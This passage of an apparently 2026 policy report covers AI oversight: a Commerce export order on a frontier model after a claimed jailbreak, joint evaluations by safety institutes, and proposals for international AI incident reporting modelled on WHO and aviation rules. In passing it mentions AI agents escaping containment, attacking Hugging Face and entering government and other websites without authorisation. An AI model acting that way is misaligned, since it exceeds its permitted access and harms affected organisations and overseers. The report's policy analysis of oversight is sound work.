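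The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially notifies a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security, an online law journal, notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor exports to China. Officials don't have to hold a hearing or publish reasons first, so they can act quickly and outsiders have difficulty checking their decisions.

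Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the order's legal basis novel and uncertain. Commerce cited section 744.22 of the export rules, which concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from every country. The letter didn't say which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Commerce also cited a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

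The harder legal question is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But a Fable 5 user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. In 2016 the department said that potential access to a technology is not a release if it doesn't reveal the technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

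The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The essay answers that engineers can likewise sometimes reconstruct source code from a compiled program, yet the rules don't count sharing the compiled program with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

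In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the authority plausible but the facts unclear. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion Legaltech sued, so the courts may never have to decide.

The evidence behind the order is even less clear than its legal basis. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The jailbreak involved asking Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic says the demonstration it saw revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

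Anthropic also says that the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total helping to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. The company had an interest in playing down the flaw, and the government may have known something it didn't share. But without a published test, outsiders can't tell whether officials misread an ordinary weakness or found a danger that the earlier testers had missed.

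The end of the episode was just as opaque. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. When Commerce lifted the remaining controls, Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate further, according to the German broadcaster DW. No published result compares Fable 5's safeguards before and after those promises.

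The order therefore added no public evidence about whether the model was safe. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that the United States needs the kind of standing evaluation body the June order avoided creating. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes the secret framework and export controls together as licensing that is "voluntary" in name only.

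Developers that have seen a product taken off the market after one demonstration of a flaw also have a reason to limit what outside testers look for. A right to a second test before any shutdown would reduce that incentive, but the delay could be dangerous if the flaw were real.

### Testing the same models together

The ten institutes in the international Network for AI measurement, which act by consensus, have tried to improve their methods by testing models together. The first two exercises used models whose weights Meta, Mistral and Google had published, so the institutes could run them without negotiating access.

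| Exercise | Led by | Models | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, invented facts in answers about a supplied text, ability in several languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Safeguards against five kinds of harm, in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Singapore; United Kingdom for cybersecurity | A mix of open and closed models | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud, hacking |

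The February exercise used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in languages that included Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. Its report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found that the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and type of harm. The reliability of the automated grader, a language model whose verdicts the institutes compared with those of human reviewers, also varied with both. A test that works well in English may therefore give misleading results in another language, even if everyone follows the same procedure.

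The published results can't cleanly show how much two institutes would differ on the same test. Singapore's institute ran the models, while members translated prompts and reviewed answers in their own languages. If a model looked safer in French than in Korean, the cause could be the model, the translation, stricter reviewers or chance. An even spread of prompts over ten languages and five kinds of harm would give about 120 prompts per combination. At an 80% refusal rate, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, so a five-point gap between two languages might be due to chance.

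Testing agents adds more ways for institutes to get different scores. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of completing a hacking task on each try. An institute that allows one try will usually record a failure, while one that allows ten will record at least one success 97% of the time (1 − 0.7^10). Neither has made an error, but a reader who doesn't know the number of tries could conclude that they tested different agents. The July exercise focused on problems like this and was not meant to rank the models.

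Several institutes could measure their disagreement directly by each running the same test from scratch on the same version of a model, then grading an identical set of answers without seeing one another's verdicts. They don't need authority over the developer to do this with open models. With closed models, the developer would have to keep the same version available to all of them, which a law or contract could require.

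Authority could also make evaluators disclose details such as their prompts and the number of tries. Prescribing the whole test in law would be riskier, because developers could train their models to pass it and officials might take years to replace it.

### Results that the public can't see

The American framework's secrecy limits what others can learn from it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration had finished the framework by early August, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found it still unpublished in mid-October. It was therefore unclear which models the framework covered and whether it barred developers from sharing those models with foreign governments.

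CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor a developer has to publish the result of a review or disclose that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to say that his company had submitted Astra for review, and he called the process "productive". If another company says nothing, the public can't tell whether its model passed, failed or was never reviewed. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, has asked the White House to release the framework.

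An evaluator can reasonably withhold details that would help criminals or spoil a test, but it could still publish the version tested, the length and depth of its access, the kinds of danger it examined, and whether serious problems remained at release. A statute or the agreement that gives an institute its access could require such a summary. AISI's report on two years of testing shows trends across the industry, but a buyer deciding whether to trust a new model needs results for that model.

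Giving a government more power over developers won't necessarily make more results public. An agency that approves a release has a reason to hide a test that later makes the approval look careless, and an agency that depends on developers' goodwill may avoid embarrassing them. A fixed duty to publish would make it harder for either agency to withhold results.

### Evaluators inside the companies

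In September 2026, Amodei promised in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would embed outside evaluators, and Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who stay for months could observe a model during training and examine the logs soon after an escape, instead of testing only the finished model shortly before its release.

Embedded evaluators are not guaranteed freedom to investigate, even if they are there all the time. They could face limits like those OpenAI set for METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face attack, unless a contract settled in advance who chose them, what they could see, and whether they could publish findings the company disliked. They might also grow sympathetic to colleagues they saw every day or hope for a job with the developer.

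American nuclear plants show how a legally binding version could work. The NRC, which regulates them, stations inspectors at each plant, and its rules require the operator to give them the same immediate access that regular employees have. The NRC employs the inspectors and pays them largely from fees that every operator must pay, so a plant can't replace an inspector with a more lenient one. It also normally limits inspectors to seven years at one site, so that they don't become too close to the operator.

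The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant but still missed the corrosion that workers discovered in 2002, so access and independence help only if inspectors recognise what they see. But a utility that ended an inspector's access after a critical report would be breaking the law, not just a voluntary commitment.

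## Can an international body bind governments to report?

Unlike a nuclear utility, a government has no regulator above it, yet almost all governments have accepted legal duties to report dangerous outbreaks and to investigate air crashes. The two UN agencies that run these systems cannot fine a government that stays silent. The duties work best when outsiders can discover an event themselves, publish what they know and make a government worse off for hiding it. Several plans from the autumn of 2026 would have governments share reports of AI incidents, but none yet would make a government worse off for failing to report.

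### Twenty-four hours to report an outbreak

The International Health Regulations bind 196 states. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after China had concealed the early spread of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease. The previous version required reports of only three diseases, so a new one fell outside it. Under the current rules, a government takes these steps:

1. Its health authorities assess an urgent event within 48 hours of learning about it.
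2. They answer four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread abroad? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?
3. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, within 24 hours of the assessment. A few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, always require a notification.
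4. The government keeps WHO informed, for example with case numbers and laboratory results.

An event can qualify before it has killed anyone. A similar test for AI would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which was unexpected and could have spread to other companies' systems.

WHO may use news reports, doctors' messages and other unofficial sources without waiting for a government to notify it. WHO says these sources supply more than 60% of first reports of outbreaks. When it learns of an event this way, it asks the government to confirm it, and the government must give at least a first reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate and the danger is serious enough, WHO can share what it knows with other states.

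In January 2025, for example, sources inside Tanzania told WHO about suspected cases of Marburg disease, a haemorrhagic fever similar to Ebola. WHO published the news on 14 January. Tanzania's health minister denied that there was an outbreak, but six days later the country's president confirmed a case.

The Regulations contain no penalties, and a dispute can go to arbitration only if the governments involved agree. Honest reporting, however, can be costly. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days many countries stopped flights from southern Africa. Applied to governments, the earlier model of a company's decision to report would set the fine for silence at zero and include lost tourism and trade in the cost of reporting. A government that cared only about these costs would report mainly when it expected others to find out.

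### COVID-19 and the limits of the health rules

*COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, describes how doctors in Wuhan noticed patients with unexplained pneumonia in December 2019. On 30 December the city's health commission sent hospitals urgent notices about these patients, and copies soon appeared online. WHO learned of the cases from public sources on 31 December, asked the Chinese government about them on 1 January and received information on 3 January. It declared an international emergency on 30 January. The panel thought WHO could have declared it by 22 January.

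The panel blamed both the rules and the people applying them. It concluded that the alert system was too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus, and that the Regulations restricted WHO more than they helped it act. It wanted WHO to be able to publish information about such outbreaks immediately, without a government's approval, and to send investigators at short notice. Unofficial sources had alerted WHO within about a day of the Wuhan notices, but WHO then depended on China for most of the facts.

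The share of outbreaks that governments report on time is hard to measure because hidden outbreaks are missing from the count. WHO has better data on whether countries are able to comply. By 2014, seven years after the Regulations took effect, only 64 states said they had built the surveillance and other capacities the rules require. More recent capacity scores average about 65%, but governments assess themselves, and a country with excellent laboratories can still withhold their findings.

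*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection* (Chan, Brewer et al., 2010) found that the median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from about 30 days in 1996 to about 14 in 2009. The internet and better laboratory tests spread during the same years, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new rules alone.

Amendments to the Regulations that took effect in September 2025 create a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency", require each state to name an authority to coordinate its work under the rules, and set up a committee of states to help with implementation. The committee cannot punish anyone. The amendments don't give WHO a right to inspect or the power to publish immediately that the panel wanted. The United States still rejected them in July 2025, so they don't bind it.

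### How airspace gives aviation audits their force

The Chicago Convention of 1944 requires a country to investigate serious air accidents in its territory. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, that country must quickly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country where the airline is based. It should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within 12 months if possible. The other countries can send representatives to the investigation. A crash is hard to hide, unlike the near misses that pilots report confidentially, and the law lets several governments see the evidence.

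ICAO has audited its member states since 1999. Its auditors examine how a country licenses pilots, supervises airlines and investigates accidents, and ICAO publishes the share of its requirements that the country meets. If auditors find an immediate danger that the country fails to correct, ICAO posts a public warning, but it can't ground an airline.

The United States and the European Union can do something close to that. Since 1992 the FAA has judged whether other countries supervise their airlines to ICAO's standards. If a country fails, its airlines can't add routes to the United States, and American airlines can't sell seats on those carriers' flights as their own. The EU has kept a list of banned airlines since 2006 and sometimes bans every airline from a country.

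Thailand faced both kinds of pressure. ICAO issued a public warning in June 2015 because Thailand had not fixed serious weaknesses in how it certified airlines, and the FAA downgraded the country's rating that December. Thailand set up a new aviation regulator and checked its airlines again. ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore the rating until April 2025.

Countries have met just under 70% of ICAO's audited requirements on average in recent years, but fewer than 60% of those on accident investigation, one of the weakest areas. In 2023 the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted reports on only 96 of 214 accidents from the previous five years (45%). Governments had published 31 of those reports within a year. Some accidents were too recent for a final report, but they can't account for most of the missing reports.

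The FAA's reviews may help explain this pattern. They cover pilot licensing, airline operations and the condition of aircraft, but not accident investigation. A country can therefore publish its crash reports late without losing access to the American market. Investigations are also expensive, and a small country may have few experts, so the lack of a penalty is probably only part of the reason.

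Powerful countries can also escape pressure. A China Eastern airliner crashed in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. China issued short statements on the first two anniversaries but had published no final report by the third. The aircraft was American-made, so US investigators had a right to take part, but publishing the report was up to China. No major market closed its airspace to Chinese airlines over the delay.

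| Source of pressure | Outbreaks | Air accidents | AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who else can detect the event? | Doctors, journalists, countries that test travellers | Witnesses, foreign investigators, manufacturers | Victims, cloud providers, researchers; often nobody if an agent stays inside its developer's systems |
| Who can publish without the government's consent? | WHO, under certain conditions | ICAO, for audit results | No international body has an agreed right to |
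| What can other states do? | Restrict travel, which may punish honest reporting | Restrict airlines from countries with weak supervision | Nothing that states have agreed |

The last row shows the most important difference between the two older systems. South Africa lost flights because it reported a danger, whereas Thailand's airlines lost opportunities because their government had supervised them badly. If governments blocked AI models from any country that disclosed an escape, they would repeat the mistake of the Omicron travel bans. They would do better to penalize countries that hide an incident or have no system for finding one.

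### What the autumn proposals ask of governments

Five initiatives followed the summer's incidents. None carries a penalty for a government that fails to report.

| Initiative in 2026 | What governments would do about incidents | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Norway–Finland declaration, 21 September | Develop shared reporting of serious incidents and explore a UN institution | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch; others later |
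| US–China channel, announced 25 September | Alert each other to serious incidents | The United States and China |
| Scientists' letter, 13 October | Create a body that keeps a registry of significant security incidents | About 400 scientists |
| Singapore's pilot, 28 October | Agree on categories of incident, then test secure ways to share reports | Singapore; no published list of participants |
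| Paris call, 9 November | Strengthen early warnings and notification, and study a mechanism for cooperation | Six governments and ten AI companies |

The declaration led by Norway and Finland makes its firmest demand of companies. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks them for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. It asks UN member states only to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models reach certain capability levels. The declaration does not define those levels or create an agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out.

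The institution's sponsors have left its form open. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, prefers something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) within the UN, but doesn't want countries to reject the idea just because the UN is involved. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, has also compared the institution to the IAEA (Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026)). He hopes that the G7 and G20 groups of large economies will take up the idea, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

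The IAEA's experience shows how hard it is to bind the most powerful states. Its inspectors can check nuclear material in most countries under agreements those countries signed, and it can refer violations to the UN Security Council. But the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, accept inspections only at facilities they choose to offer. An AI agency on the same terms could have the least power in the United States and China, which host most frontier developers.

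Scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, consider voluntary commitments by industry inadequate and want firmer rules. *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report, 2026) describes the body they propose. It would set containment standards for models with advanced hacking abilities, and these models would at first have no connection to outside networks. The body would also keep an incident registry that should eventually become public, but a summary of the scientists' letter doesn't explain how the body would learn of an incident that a government or company concealed.

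Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an AI incident reporting pilot at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, he recommends that willing countries first agree on incident categories and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. The pilot would include near misses, which Wong notes may fall outside existing reporting rules. It would also gather information from governments and businesses that use AI models, since most safety information now comes from developers.

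The Paris call has the widest set of commitments. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories agreed to strengthen notification of serious incidents, including possible losses of control, and to publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public repository. The testing would build on the work of the ten-member international Network. Governments also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks. These could provide some independent detection, because an engineer could tell a government about an incident the company had not disclosed.

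Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or system of sanctions in the French presidency's announcement. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after taking part in the meeting that states could monitor models in different ways. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to raise AI during his country's G20 presidency in 2027.

### Who has not signed

The United States and China have signed neither the Norway–Finland declaration nor the Paris call. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attended the Paris meeting, but BetaKit lists only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as government signatories. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere had signed, but Google and Meta had not.

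Britain, France, Italy and Poland had not endorsed the declaration when Norway and Finland launched it. France later did, along with Switzerland, Cyprus, Sierra Leone and others. The Straits Times counted 11 later endorsements by 28 October, while The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* counted nine.

The US–China channel is the only one of the five that includes both leading AI powers. Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials on 20 September and kept export controls on chips out of the talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Five days later the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel", and China's State Council confirmed it in almost the same words (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

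Neither statement defines a reportable incident. Bessent described the channel again in November but gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent described an understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Neither article reports that the channel had opened.

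Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed about what should trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack on Hugging Face would probably meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's if the victim were in the other country.

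### A small start without the largest powers

Wong wants to begin with a "practical and flexible approach" and build confidence before attempting a wider framework. A few countries could agree on a reporting form within months, learn which questions people misunderstand, and give later members a form that already works. The nuclear industry's experience offers some support for this. Around 1980 the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly wealthy countries, began exchanging reports of incidents at its members' power plants, and the IAEA later extended the exchange to other countries. But the first members already ran most of the world's reactors, whereas the countries most likely to join Singapore's pilot host few frontier developers.

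The pilot's member countries can still learn something from incidents that begin elsewhere. Australia and Germany both signed the Norway–Finland declaration, and OpenAI's agents entered Australian government sites and took over a German website in 2026. Governments, hospitals and businesses in member countries could report such intrusions without the US government's permission, though they would not have the developer's logs.

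An invented example gives a rough idea of the limit. Suppose 100 incidents occur in a year, of which 70 begin at American developers, 20 at Chinese ones and ten in pilot countries. Half of the American and Chinese incidents reach outside systems, and 40% of those hit organisations in pilot countries. The pilot could then receive reports of at most 28 incidents, made up of its members' own ten and 18 foreign ones (90 × 0.5 × 0.4). If the United States joined and required full reporting, the maximum would rise to at least 84. Fewer would actually be reported in both cases, because people would miss some incidents and withhold others.

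Companies could expand reporting without their governments. OpenAI and Anthropic have already agreed to the Paris call, and they could send reports directly to a pilot. This would be less dependable than government participation. In September the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from Britain's testers, and it could ask them to withhold incident reports too.

The pilot's members also lack the leverage the FAA has over Thai airlines. Most of the world's airlines want access to American and European airports, but European companies and governments want access to American AI models. If the EU blocked a model because its developer's home government had no reporting system, the block would also hurt European users. The threat of a block would be more credible if customers could switch to another model.

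Some critics would rather enforce existing laws. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the United States to apply their current laws on AI and hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has also said the AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI, according to Report. The Act can bind an American developer even if the US government joins no international agreement. However, its definition of a serious incident leaves out most near misses, which a voluntary pilot could collect.

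Starting with a small membership therefore makes sense, as long as governments don't treat it as a substitute for including the United States and China. The body could easily adopt two of WHO's methods by accepting reports from unofficial sources and asking the government concerned to respond within 24 hours, even if that government is not a member. Publishing a list of unanswered requests would put some pressure on governments that ignored them, though probably less on the United States or China than on smaller countries.

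Competition makes the United States and China unlikely to accept much more soon. Trump has said he is reluctant to add safeguards because he wants to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US security official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said September's modest agreements may be close to the most the relationship can bear.

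Even a direct channel between Washington and Beijing depends on domestic law. Triolo argues that both governments must first require large AI companies to report serious incidents at home, then agree on when to notify each other. The United States has no such federal requirement, and California's law doesn't cover most escapes that injure nobody. Unless a developer volunteered the information or a victim complained, American officials might have nothing to pass on to Beijing.
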